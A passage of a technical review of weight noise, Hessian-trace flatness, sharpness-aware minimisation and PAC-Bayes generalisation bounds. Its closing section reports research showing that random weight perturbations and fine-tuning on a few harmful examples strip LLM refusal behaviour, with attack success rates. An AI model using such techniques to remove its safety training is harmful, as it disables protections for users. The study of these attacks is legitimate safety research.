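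When tested without noise, the network reached 79.3% accuracy if it had also been trained without noise. Every level of random training noise lowered this figure, while sharpness-aware minimisation raised it to 81.2%. With test noise of 0.02, sharpness-aware minimisation was still more accurate than the best random-noise training (79.1% against 77.7%), but at 0.07 it was less accurate (53.6% against 61.4%).

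Large perturbations early in training lead the weights into regions where the gradient is very small, which slows learning. Jacobson and colleagues therefore started with no perturbation and increased it gradually. At a test noise of 0.07, this raised accuracy to 65.3% for training with random noise and 60.2% for sharpness-aware minimisation. In simulations of two kinds of analogue memory, training with random noise again did better on the device with large errors, while sharpness-aware minimisation did better on the one with small errors.

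## Using weight noise to measure and reduce curvature

Weight noise raises the loss roughly in proportion to the Hessian trace, so one can estimate the trace from the increase in loss and lower it by training on the Gaussian-expected loss. Zhang, Li and Ju do both in noise stability optimisation, a training method whose journal version appeared in 2024. The method lowered the trace on every dataset they tried. The underlying second-order approximation was accurate in a direct test at small noise levels, but their generalisation bound also relies on it at larger ones, where it can be very inaccurate.

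### One gradient on each side of the weights

The simplest way to train on the Gaussian-expected loss is to add a fresh noise vector U to the weights at each step and compute the gradient at the perturbed weights. Zhang, Li and Ju tried this while fine-tuning ResNet-34, a pretrained image classifier, on three small datasets. Test accuracy rose from 59.8% to 60.4% on aircraft, from 76.0% to 76.3% on indoor scenes and from 61.7% to 62.3% on photographs of the retina. Every gain is smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary training over five runs. Only the gain on indoor scenes is below half a point, although they describe the gains that way.

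Laplace and uniform noise gave similar results, as expected if only the variance matters. Binomial noise left training accuracy at about 20% on two of the datasets, which the second-order approximation does not predict for noise with mean zero and the same variance.

A Taylor expansion of the gradient suggests why plain noise helps so little:

∇L(w + U) = ∇L(w) + HU + ½∇(UᵀHU) + …

The last term shown averages to σ²/2 times the gradient of the Hessian trace. This is the part that steers training towards flat regions. HU averages to zero, but in a single draw at small σ it is much larger than that part, just as the linear term is much larger than the curvature term in the loss.

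Noise stability optimisation computes the gradient at w + U and w − U and updates the weights using their average, so the term HU, the Hessian times the noise, cancels. The method can average several pairs per step. With one pair, each step takes two gradient computations, as in sharpness-aware minimisation, compared with one in ordinary training.

The two-weight network with loss ½(aw − 1)² shows the effect at a = w = 1. The table gives the gradient with respect to a after steps of 0.1 in each weight.

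| Weights after the step | Gradient in a | Average of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.1, w = 1.1 | 0.231 | 0.030 |
| a = 0.9, w = 0.9 | −0.171 | 0.030 |
| a = 1.1, w = 0.9 | −0.009 | −0.010 |
| a = 0.9, w = 1.1 | −0.011 | −0.010 |

Both columns have a mean of 0.010, which is the exact gradient of the Gaussian-expected loss at σ = 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.144 for the single gradients and 0.020 for the paired ones. Averaging two independent draws, which takes the same amount of computation as a pair, would only reduce the standard deviation from 0.144 to 0.10.

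Zhang, Li and Ju report that in the ResNet-34 experiments, pairs gave 3.6% higher test accuracy than two independent draws. This may be a relative figure, since the method beat plain noise by an average of 2.4 percentage points on the three datasets above. The final Hessian trace was 10.6% lower than with plain noise. Using two pairs per step raised accuracy by a further 1.2%.

### Smoothing as an aid to optimisation

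Gaussian averaging has an older use in optimisation, where the extra curvature term is an unwanted side effect. In *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright (2012) minimise convex functions that may have kinks, such as |v|. Averaging m noisy gradients at each step gives a more accurate gradient estimate, but earlier guarantees for functions with kinks did not improve with m. Gaussian averaging of the function removes the kinks, which allows the use of faster methods designed for smooth functions.

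Their algorithm draws m noise vectors at each step, takes a gradient at each perturbed point and averages them. For noise drawn uniformly from a ball, the expected error after T steps is at most

L₀R (10 d^(1/4)/T + 5/√(Tm)),

where L₀ is the steepest slope of the function and R measures the distance to the minimum. Gaussian noise gives a similar rate. With 10,000 variables and 10,000 steps, increasing m from 1 to 100 lowers the bound from 0.06 L₀R to 0.015 L₀R.

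Duchi and colleagues want the minimum of the original function, so they shrink the noise roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. Zhang, Li and Ju keep σ fixed to bias training toward low curvature. They also tried raising σ gradually during training, but found no significant benefit.

Neither group's convergence proof needs the second-order approximation. For a loss whose gradient changes at a limited rate, Zhang, Li and Ju show that their method finds a point where the gradient of the Gaussian-expected loss is small. With k pairs per step over T steps, the squared length of that gradient falls in proportion to 1/√(kT), and they construct an example in which it falls no faster. But the proof does not use the fact that HU cancels within a pair. The same bound on the variance from weight noise holds for a single unpaired draw, so the theorem does not explain why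 pairs work better.

### What happened to the trace and the accuracy

In some problems, such as matrix sensing, a low Hessian trace demonstrably leads to the right answer. The task in matrix sensing is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from random linear measurements. The model represents the matrix as WWᵀ, and many choices of W can fit the measurements perfectly. At a perfect fit, the Hessian trace is approximately proportional to the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the nuclear norm of WWᵀ (the sum of its singular values). With enough measurements, the true matrix has the smallest nuclear norm among all those that fit.

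Zhang, Li and Ju simulated this with a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5. Gradient descent overfitted the measurements. Plain noise lowered the error on new measurements, and paired noise lowered it further.

For deep networks, the link between trace and accuracy is empirical. Zhang, Li and Ju fine-tuned ResNet-34 on six image datasets and compared their method with ordinary training and three versions of sharpness-aware minimisation. In the table, "best rival" is the lowest trace or highest accuracy among those three versions, and accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs.

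| Dataset | Trace, ordinary | Trace, best rival | Trace, paired noise | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, best rival | Accuracy, paired noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,128 | 2,352 | 1,728 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13,188 | 7,382 | 5,244 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Aircraft | 5,471 | 4,298 | 3,678 | 60.5 | 62.4 | 63.2 |
| Caltech-256 | 3,674 | 3,174 | 2,958 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
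| Indoor scenes | 3,629 | 3,014 | 2,737 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| Retina | 28,607 | 12,068 | 10,970 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 67.0 |

The reported 15.8% reduction in the trace is an average across datasets, measured against the best rival on each. The largest eigenvalue was 9.7% lower on the same basis, even though sharpness-aware minimisation targets the steepest direction more directly.

Zhang, Li and Ju also report accuracy gains of up to 2.4 percentage points. The largest gain over the best competing method in the table is 1.8 points, on Retina. Retina has only 250 test images, so this gain corresponds to four or five images. On the other five datasets the gains are between 0.5 and 1.0 points.

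A lower trace did not always come with higher accuracy. On Caltech-256, ordinary training gave the highest trace but also the highest accuracy, 1.9 points above paired noise. Of the three versions of sharpness-aware minimisation, the one that does not normalise the length of its step had the lowest trace on five datasets but the lowest accuracy on all six. In a separate test, increasing the standard version's step from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered the trace from 3,159 to 3,028 and the accuracy from 76.6% to 73.8%.

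The method also helped in training CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, where it lowered the trace from 144 with sharpness-aware minimisation to 119 and raised correct retrievals from 36.9% to 37.5%. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 39.2% on one set of reasoning questions and from 71.1% to 75.2% on another. The GPT-2 gains are larger than those on images, but the method's developers reported them, and none of the later papers considered here repeats the comparison. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) credits paired noise with better control of the trace, but only in a review of earlier work.

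Later research has focused on a related two-point estimate that uses only values of the loss:

[L(w + μu) − L(w − μu)] u / 2μ,

where u is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. By Stein's lemma, its average is the gradient of the Gaussian-expected loss at noise level μ. Optimisation with such estimates is called zeroth-order because it needs no derivatives. In a test with 200 variables and 100,000 steps, Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered the Hessian trace for all three random seeds. The choice of μ involved a trade-off between a stronger preference for low trace and a larger optimisation error.

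*Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies another way in which the trace matters. Suppose the loss has the same curvature λ in all d directions. With learning rate η, ordinary gradient descent is stable if η < 2/λ. The random directions of the two-point estimate add variance, and the mean squared distance to the minimum shrinks only if

η < 2/(tr H + 2λ).

With λ = 1 and d = 10,000, this limit is about 0.0002, compared with 2 for gradient descent. Training at a fixed learning rate therefore becomes unstable where the trace is too large, even if μ is so small that the curvature penalty is negligible. The paper finds that the trace stays close to the stability threshold throughout training. Noise stability optimisation averages two gradients, which gives the exact gradient on a quadratic loss, so this mechanism does not apply directly to that method.

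### Testing the second-order approximation directly

Zhang, Li and Ju compared the perturbation gap with σ²/2 times the Hessian trace in three trained networks. They averaged the gap over 100 noise draws and measured both quantities on the training set.

| Network | Task | Range of σ | Growth of σ² over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.020–0.030 | 125% |
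| BERT-Base, a 12-layer language model | Whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) | 0.0070–0.0080 | 31% |
| Two-layer graph network | Classifying the nodes of a graph (COLLAB) | 0.040–0.050 | 56% |

The text and appendix give an approximation error below 3%. The figure caption says only that the two quantities are of the same order, and the paper does not tabulate the values.

An error below 3% would be far smaller than the remainder bounds could realistically guarantee for a network like BERT-Base, which has about 110 million weights. The test also measures the trace separately instead of relying on how the gap grows with σ.

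With 100 draws, though, sampling error alone could exceed 3%. Even at a minimum, where the gradient adds no variation, the standard error is below 3% only if the curvature is spread over at least 23 directions. If fewer directions dominated, agreement within 3% would be partly due to chance.

None of the ranges covers a doubling of σ. For BERT, a gap proportional to σ would grow by 14% over the range and one proportional to σ² by 31%, so the slope provides little extra information. Zhang, Li and Ju later train BERT at σ = 0.01, just outside the tested range. If the error is 3% at 0.008 and comes from the fourth-order term, it would be about 5% at 0.01, which is still small.

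The test did not include ResNet-34, the network used in the main experiments, where noise levels were between 0.008 and 0.012. At σ = 0.01, the approximation predicts an increase in loss of 0.09 for the CIFAR-10 network trained with paired noise, but 1.43 for the Retina network after ordinary training. The increase for Retina is nearly as large as the total loss from guessing uniformly among its five classes, which is 1.61. The approximation may therefore be good for the CIFAR-10 network and poor for the Retina network.

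### A generalisation bound from the trace

The preceding PAC-Bayes bounds apply to networks with noisy weights. Zhang, Li and Ju use the second-order approximation to turn such a bound into one for the network without noise. They start from a form of the theorem in which the loss lies between 0 and C and β is any number between 0 and 1:

E[L_D(w + U)] ≤ (1/β) E[L_S(w + U)] + C(KL + log(1/δ)) / (2β(1 − β)n).

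If the prior is centred on the pretrained weights and fine-tuning moves them by at most r, the KL divergence is at most r²/2σ². The next step replaces each Gaussian-expected loss with the loss plus σ²/2 times the Hessian trace. The population trace then appears on the left and the training trace, divided by β, on the right. If the two traces are nearly equal and no larger than α, most of the curvature cancels, leaving

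L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w)/β + (1 − β)ασ²/2β + Cr²/(4β(1 − β)σ²n) + corrections.

At the σ that best balances the curvature and distance terms, their sum is √(Cαr²/2n)/β. Zhang, Li and Ju choose a slightly different σ and state the result as

L_D(w) ≤ (1 + ε)L_S(w) + (1 + ε)√(Cαr²/n) + corrections, with ε = (1 − β)/β.

The theorem requires a bounded loss, which excludes ordinary cross-entropy. It also requires a Hessian that exists everywhere and changes at a limited rate, which excludes ReLU networks. The weights must stay within distance r of the centre of the prior, and α must be at least as large as the Hessian trace for every permitted set of weights and every possible example. However, the proof needs a limit on the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, because a Hessian with zero trace can still have large eigenvalues.

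Zhang, Li and Ju call the bound non-vacuous, meaning that it matches the scale of observed generalisation gaps when they insert measured traces. But they measured these traces at particular weights and averaged them over the training set, whereas α is a maximum. On Retina, ordinary training ended with a trace of 28,607 and paired noise with 10,970. If both solutions lie within the permitted region, α must be at least 28,607 for both, so the theorem gives them the same curvature term. The trace also fell during training, so weights closer to the starting point had larger traces than the final ones.

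Even with measured traces, the result depends heavily on r and C, and the paper does not give their values for these experiments. With r = 1 and C = 10, for example, the square-root term is 0.62 for CIFAR-10 but 8.9 for Retina, close to the largest possible loss.

The corrections are a more serious problem. They shrink as n grows, but their constants increase with the number of weights. One of them limits the difference between the training and population Hessians, and for p weights the proof gives it as

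(2αpσ²/β) √(log(C₃n/δ)/n),

where C₃ is another constant and the logarithm is at least log(4p). ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights. With the CIFAR-10 trace and σ = 0.01, this correction is about 150,000, although the loss itself cannot exceed C. The complete bound is therefore vacuous for this network, whatever the value of the square-root term.

A further difficulty is that making ε small requires a large σ, because β must be close to 1 and the chosen noise variance is proportional to 1/(1 − β). For β = 0.95 and the CIFAR-10 values above, σ is 0.085, about eight times the noise level used in training. At that level, the second-order approximation predicts a loss increase of 6.2, far outside the range of the direct test.

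### How a bound can become minus infinity

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, show what can happen when the noise is too large for the approximation. They study bounds based on mutual information, which measures how much the final weights reveal about the training set. Weights that reveal little cannot have a large generalisation error (population loss minus training loss).

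Ordinary training can produce weights that reveal an unlimited amount. The proof therefore considers imaginary weights W + N, with Gaussian noise added at every training step. Let s² be the total noise variance in each weight, and let G(W) be the expected generalisation error. The noisy weights satisfy G(W + N) ≤ A/s, where A depends on how much the training steps vary from run to run. Returning to the real weights gives

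G(W) ≤ A/s + [G(W) − G(W + N)].

This holds for any noise level. The bracket is the perturbation gap of the training loss minus that of the population loss, and to second order it equals ½s²Δ, where Δ is the training trace minus the population trace. A bound that Wang and Mao published in 2022 thus becomes, in practice,

G(W) ≤ A/s + ½s²Δ,

minimised over s. If Δ is positive, the best noise level is the cube root of A/Δ.

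In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues estimated the population trace on validation images and found it orders of magnitude larger than the training trace. That makes Δ negative, so both terms fall as s grows. With A = 0.1 and Δ = −10, for example, the formula gives 0.95 at s = 0.1, −1.05 at s = 0.5 and −4.9 at s = 1. The bound therefore has no minimum, and optimising it over s gives minus infinity.

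Peng and colleagues conjecture that the approximation causes the problem. They are right, because the exact bracket cannot fall without limit when the loss is bounded. As s grows, the noisy weights lose all information about the training set and G(W + N) goes to zero. The bracket then approaches G(W), so the exact bound approaches the true generalisation error, while the second-order version goes to minus infinity.

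The absurd result can be avoided by assuming that noise does not lower the population loss and leaving out the population trace. The formula then has a minimum, though possibly at a very high noise level. The table gives the average noise levels that Peng and colleagues found across different learning rates and batch sizes, assuming 10,000 training steps. It includes an earlier bound by Neu and colleagues and three versions of the bound by Peng and colleagues, which differ in λ, a setting that controls how strongly they reduce A. The last column gives the increase in loss that the second-order approximation would predict for a Hessian trace of 1,000.

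| Bound | Total noise level s | Predicted increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Mao | 0.39 | 77 |
| Neu and colleagues | 0.12 | 7.2 |
| Peng and colleagues, λ = 1 | 0.054 | 1.5 |
| Peng and colleagues, λ = 1,000 | 0.0066 | 0.02 |
| Peng and colleagues, λ = 10⁹ | 0.0014 | 0.001 |

Most weights in a ResNet-18 start with a standard deviation between about 0.02 and 0.06, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.39 is much larger than the weights themselves. The predicted increase of 77 is also impossible, because Peng and colleagues cap the loss at 27.6. The predicted increases in the last two rows are no larger than the gaps at which Zhang, Li and Ju found good agreement, though they tested different networks.

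Peng and colleagues reach these low noise levels by first shifting the imaginary weights, mainly along flat directions, to cancel most of the variation between training runs. This makes A much smaller. The best noise level is proportional to the cube root of A, so a millionfold reduction in A lowers the best noise level a hundredfold. The theorem's remainder still grows with the square of the number of weights, so the theorem alone does not prove that the approximation is accurate.

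In Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the resulting bound was only a few per cent above the true generalisation error. Almost all of the bound's value comes from the shift term, and the term containing the trace is nearly zero. Calculating the shift term requires the gradient of the population loss, which they estimate from validation data. They name this as the main limitation of their bound.

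Their measurements also weaken the case for Zhang, Li and Ju's bound, in which α must be at least as large as the population trace. If the population trace is 100 times the training trace, using the training trace for α makes the square-root term ten times too small.

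## Why rescaling the weights changes the measured flatness

The Hessian trace depends on both the function a network computes and how its weights represent that function. Two networks that give the same output for every input can therefore react very differently to the same amount of noise in every weight. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the usual measures of flatness cannot by themselves explain why networks generalise.

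### The same function with a larger trace

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. We can therefore multiply the weights and biases entering a hidden layer by α, and divide the weights leaving it by α, without changing what the network computes.

The two-weight network has the same symmetry, since its output depends only on the product aw. At a = w = 1 the trace is 2. At a = 10 and w = 0.1 the network computes the same function, but the trace is 100.01. With σ = 0.1, the Gaussian-expected loss rises from 0.01005 to 0.5001, which is no better than always outputting zero. The loss rises because the noise in w has a standard deviation equal to w, and a multiplies that noise by ten.

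In general, let T₁ be the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for the weights entering the hidden layer, and T₂ the sum for the weights leaving it. After rescaling, the trace is

T₁/α² + α²T₂.

If both sums are positive, rescaling can make the trace arbitrarily large, but never smaller than 2√(T₁T₂). For the two-weight network this minimum is 2, so a = w = 1 is already the flattest version.

Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. In a deep ReLU network, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once, so ignoring a few steep directions doesn't help. For worst-case sharpness, rescaling can shrink the first layer until a step of the permitted length sets it to zero, after which the network's output no longer depends on its input. If flatness means the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant, every minimum of a ReLU network is infinitely flat.

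### What the objection refutes

Rescaling the weights can change the trace under equal noise without changing the function the network computes. Any network that generalises well can be rescaled to have a larger trace than any given network that generalises badly, so a small trace is not necessary for good generalisation. Training for a small trace can improve accuracy only if it changes the function the network learns.

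Rescaling the weights changes the size of a PAC-Bayes bound but does not invalidate it, because the bound holds for every posterior, including one centred on badly scaled weights. One version of the bound adds KL/λ to the noisy training loss, where KL is the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, and λ is a constant that grows with the size of the training set. Suppose the prior is centred on zero with the same noise level as the posterior, and ignore the requirement that the loss be bounded. For the two-weight network, the noise adds ½σ²(a² + w²) to the loss, to second order, and the KL divergence is (a² + w²)/(2σ²). With λ = 10,000, the best noise level is σ = 0.1 both at a = w = 1 and at a = 10, w = 0.1. The added loss and KL/λ then sum to 0.02 at the first setting and 1.00 at the second.

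Without noise, the network computes the same function with either pair of weights, so any guarantee for that function derived from the first pair also holds for the second. A large trace may mean only that the weights are badly scaled.

Dinh and colleagues point out that the original argument for flat minima rests on the KL divergence, which does not change if one rescales the prior and the posterior together with the weights. At a = 10 and w = 0.1, this rescaling would give noise of 1 in a and 0.01 in w, instead of 0.1 in both.

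The same objection applies to inputs, because preprocessing the data changes the network's input gradient. A claim about sensitivity to input noise therefore needs fixed units. Certified radii meet this condition when they refer to a stated pixel scale.

### Matching the noise to the weights

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the Gaussian version, weight wᵢ receives noise of standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|, and the perturbation gap is, to second order,

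(ρ²/2) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢwᵢ².

In the two-weight network, the noisy output is aw(1 + ρZ₁)(1 + ρZ₂), which depends on the weights only through their product. The expected loss at ρ = 0.1 is therefore exactly 0.01005 at both settings.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* shows that making the noise proportional to each weight removes the main rescaling problems in ResNets and vision transformers. Such noise does not account for every change to the weights that preserves the network's function. In a transformer's attention layers, for example, some scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the product unchanged, but it can change the effect of the noise.

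Adaptive sharpness also depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying all class scores by a constant above 1 makes a classifier more confident without changing its predictions. If the classifier already gets every training example right, both the cross-entropy and the adaptive sharpness fall towards zero as the constant grows. A common remedy is to divide the scores by their standard deviation across classes before computing the loss.

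Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, derive the right amount of noise from a PAC-Bayes bound. They let each layer l have its own noise level σ_l, chosen after training from a finite list. Let H_l be the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for that layer, and ‖W_l‖² the sum of its squared weights. With the factor ½ that they leave out of the second-order approximation, the part of the bound that depends on the noise is

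Σ_l [½σ_l²H_l + ‖W_l‖²/(2λσ_l²)].

Choosing the best σ_l for each layer gives

(1/√λ) Σ_l ‖W_l‖√H_l.

Rescaling multiplies ‖W_l‖ by α and divides √H_l by α, so their product stays the same. For the two-weight network with λ = 10,000, the sum is 0.02 at both settings, whereas equal noise gave 1.00 at the second setting.

Setting one noise level per layer does not make the measure independent of scale, because one can also rescale a single hidden unit. In an example from Tsuzuku and colleagues with two 2 × 2 weight matrices, rescaling one unit by a factor of ten raises the norm of the second matrix from 13.2 to 86.6. Their final measure, normalised sharpness, therefore sets each weight's noise level to the product of a factor for its row and a factor for its column. A separate factor for every weight would make the bound grow with the number of weights.

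Across 100 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels, normalised sharpness had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.71 for the Hessian trace. Only normalised sharpness used a loss corrected for the scale of the output, so the improvement can't be attributed to the noise levels alone. Random labels are also an extreme way to vary generalisation, and a measure that detects memorisation may still fail to rank networks trained on correct labels.

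### Invariance leaves a choice of measure

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) cites a more general reply from 2023, that flatness stays the same under any change of coordinates if one states how to measure distance between weights and transforms that rule along with the weights. But someone still has to choose the rule, and different choices can rank the same functions differently by flatness.

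Diagonal linear networks, which extend the two-weight example to several coordinates, make this easy to see. Each coefficient βᵢ of a linear function is the product of two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. For suitably standardised data, the trace is the sum of all uᵢ² + vᵢ², which rescaling changes. Noise proportional to each weight gives a sharpness proportional to Σβᵢ². If the noise in uᵢ is instead proportional to √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|), and the reverse for vᵢ, the result is proportional to Σ|βᵢ|. (*A Modern Look* prints these ratios the wrong way round.)

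Both measures are invariant under rescaling, but they can give opposite rankings. For β = (2, 0) and β = (1.2, 1.2), the first measure gives 4 and 2.88, so the second function is flatter by that measure. The first function is flatter by the other measure, which gives 2 and 2.4. Which measure predicts generalisation depends on whether the true coefficients are mostly zero. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) similarly proposes interpreting sharpness through the complexity of the learned function instead of always preferring flat solutions.

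### Whether training reaches badly scaled weights

Another reply to the objection is that training rarely produces such rescaled networks. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls them pathological counterexamples and argues that sharpness and test error are strongly correlated in practice.

We can expect some balance between layers because of how gradient descent changes the weights. Rescaling doesn't change the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to α is zero. This implies that under gradient descent with very small steps, the sums of squared weights in the two layers change at the same rate. In the two-weight network, a² − w² therefore stays constant. Training that starts from small weights of similar size ends near a = w = 1, and could reach a = 10 and w = 0.1 only if it started with a² − w² = 99.99.

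Common training methods also reduce imbalance. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, cite proofs that weight decay makes layers increasingly balanced and that large learning rates also balance them. In the two-weight network, gradient descent is stable for learning rates up to 1 at a = w = 1, but only up to 0.02 at a = 10 and w = 0.1.

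Singh and colleagues find that for a two-layer linear network with standardised inputs, the Hessian trace is close to

d₂‖W₁‖² + d₀‖W₂‖²

near the end of training, where d₀ is the number of inputs and d₂ the number of outputs. For one input and one output, this is a² + w². In ReLU-free networks that start balanced, the trace therefore does carry information about the function.

The argument is weaker for networks with normalisation layers, whose output doesn't depend on the scale of the weights before them. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, prove that training such a network with a fixed learning rate and weight decay can give the same predictions at every step as training it with an exponentially growing learning rate and a varying weight decay. The weights in the two runs differ in size, so measures that depend on weight size can increase by orders of magnitude while the test error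 stays the same.

### Correlation across trained networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of generalisation measures. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using three values for each of seven settings, such as learning rate, depth and batch size, which gives 2,187 combinations. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached about 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not confound the comparison. Repeat runs and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000 networks.

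The sharpness measures use the largest perturbation that keeps the training error at or below 10%. The equal-noise versions compare that perturbation with the overall size of the weights, and the scaled versions perturb each weight according to its own size. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The second column averages comparisons between networks that differ in only one setting.

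| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time | Depth only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal noise | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 | −0.076 |
| Gaussian, scaled noise | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.896 | −0.215 |
| Worst case, equal | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.816 | −0.359 |
| Worst case, scaled | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 |

A correlation of 0.293 means the measure ranks about 65% of pairs correctly. Sharpness measures did better overall than the other families. However, the path norm, which adds up products of weights along paths through the network, scored 0.373, higher than both Gaussian measures.

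Scaling the Gaussian noise raised the overall correlation but lowered the controlled average. The scaled measure did better when networks differed in depth or width, but worse for each of the other five settings. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure based only on depth would have an overall correlation of 0.362, almost the same as the scaled Gaussian measure. Much of the scaled measure's overall correlation may therefore come from distinguishing deep networks from shallow ones.

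The averages also hide failures in particular conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures derived from this study, using 1.6 million ranking evaluations. Each measure had at least one experimental condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction. Several measures were fairly reliable on the house-number dataset SVHN, but none was reliable across both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

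*A Modern Look* tested larger and newer networks, mainly with worst-case adaptive sharpness, and found little support for a general link:

- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative.
- For 72 versions of CLIP, sharpness did not identify the most accurate ones on ImageNet. On altered or unusual images, flatter networks tended to make more errors.
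- For 50 BERT models that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

Not all of these networks had reached near-zero training error, so the study also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the measure corrected for output scale. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68. Average-case sharpness led to similar conclusions.

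The learning rate may explain why the results conflict. Higher learning rates usually lead to flatter solutions. Higher rates also often improve generalisation when a network trains from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can damage useful features the network already has. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the equal-noise Gaussian measure scored 0.705 on networks that differed only in learning rate. Predicting that the network trained with the higher learning rate generalises better scored 0.733.

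More recently, Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50s on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same settings. Test error differed clearly between the datasets, but a PAC-Bayes measure centred on zero was almost the same for all three. The measure was less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, which fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1 after a change of optimiser that barely affected test error. Rescaling layers doesn't change the path norm, so invariance alone doesn't make a measure reliable. Comparing datasets is a harder test than the one in *A Modern Look*, which compared only networks with the same architecture and training data.

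### Does lowering sharpness improve generalisation?

A correlation across trained networks can arise because one setting, such as the learning rate, changes both sharpness and generalisation. Jiang and colleagues tried to allow for this by calculating how much information each measure still gives about which of two networks generalises better when up to two settings are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scaled worst-case measure scored 0.054 in its least favourable case, and the Gaussian measures scored about 0.02. Even the true generalisation gap scored only 0.050 after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. They count the result in favour of the scaled worst-case measure, though the test covers only the settings they varied.

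An experiment that deliberately changes sharpness provides better evidence. In the ResNet-34 experiments, paired weight noise lowered the trace on all six image datasets and raised accuracy on five. Noise also changes the path of training in other ways, so the gains show that the method works but don't prove that lower curvature is the reason. A failure would be equally hard to interpret because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, ordinary training may already favour flat solutions.

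*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes an experiment that used a rescaling-invariant flatness measure and grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. Networks generalised much later when a penalty pushed them away from flat solutions. Manipulating neural collapse, the tendency of examples from one class to cluster together inside the network, caused no such delay. This experiment gives more direct evidence that flatness plays a causal role in generalisation than a ranking of trained networks does, but the penalty may also have slowed learning in ways unrelated to flatness.

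## Noise around the weights of large language models

A small amount of further training can remove abilities from a large language model. Several groups add noise to the weights to find out how far they can move before an ability disappears. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that benchmark scores hardly change up to a certain noise level and then collapse. They also apply the Gaussian certificate to the weights to bound the damage that fine-tuning can do. The certified distance is much shorter than any fine-tuning update they measured, so their claim that noise tolerance protects against forgetting depends on experiments, which support it only in part.

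### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues introduced the idea of a basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They moved the weights of four chat models along random directions. They drew each direction from a Gaussian and rescaled it in every layer to the length of that layer's weights, so a step of 0.1 moves each layer's weights by 10% of their length. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted a request as a successful attack if the answer contained no refusal phrase.

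Almost all attacks failed near the original weights, but further out the success rate rose abruptly, like a step function. The models could lose their safety training before they lost their fluency. At a step of −0.25, Llama-2-7B answered a request for a tutorial on computer viruses in fluent English. It refused at +0.25 and produced gibberish at ±0.5.

Peng and colleagues summarise the basin by the average share of attacks that fail over steps from −0.5 to 0.5. This score was 85 for Llama-2-7B and 73 for Vicuna-7B. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded on 85% of 520 requests for Llama and 89% for Vicuna. The model with the higher score had the lower attack success rate, but two models and a difference of 4 points are weak evidence that the score predicts the risk of fine-tuning. When the training data combined 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones, success rates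 stayed below 2%.

### Flat scores, then collapse

Chen and colleagues extended the test from safety to other abilities. They added αδ to the weights, where the entries of δ are independent standard normal variables, so α is the standard deviation of the noise. They tested the noisy model on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench).

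For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7.6 billion weights, the safety score stayed at exactly 1 up to a noise level of 0.001. Knowledge and mathematics stayed at 0.76 and 0.84 up to 0.0015. The coding score fell to zero as follows:

| Noise level | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

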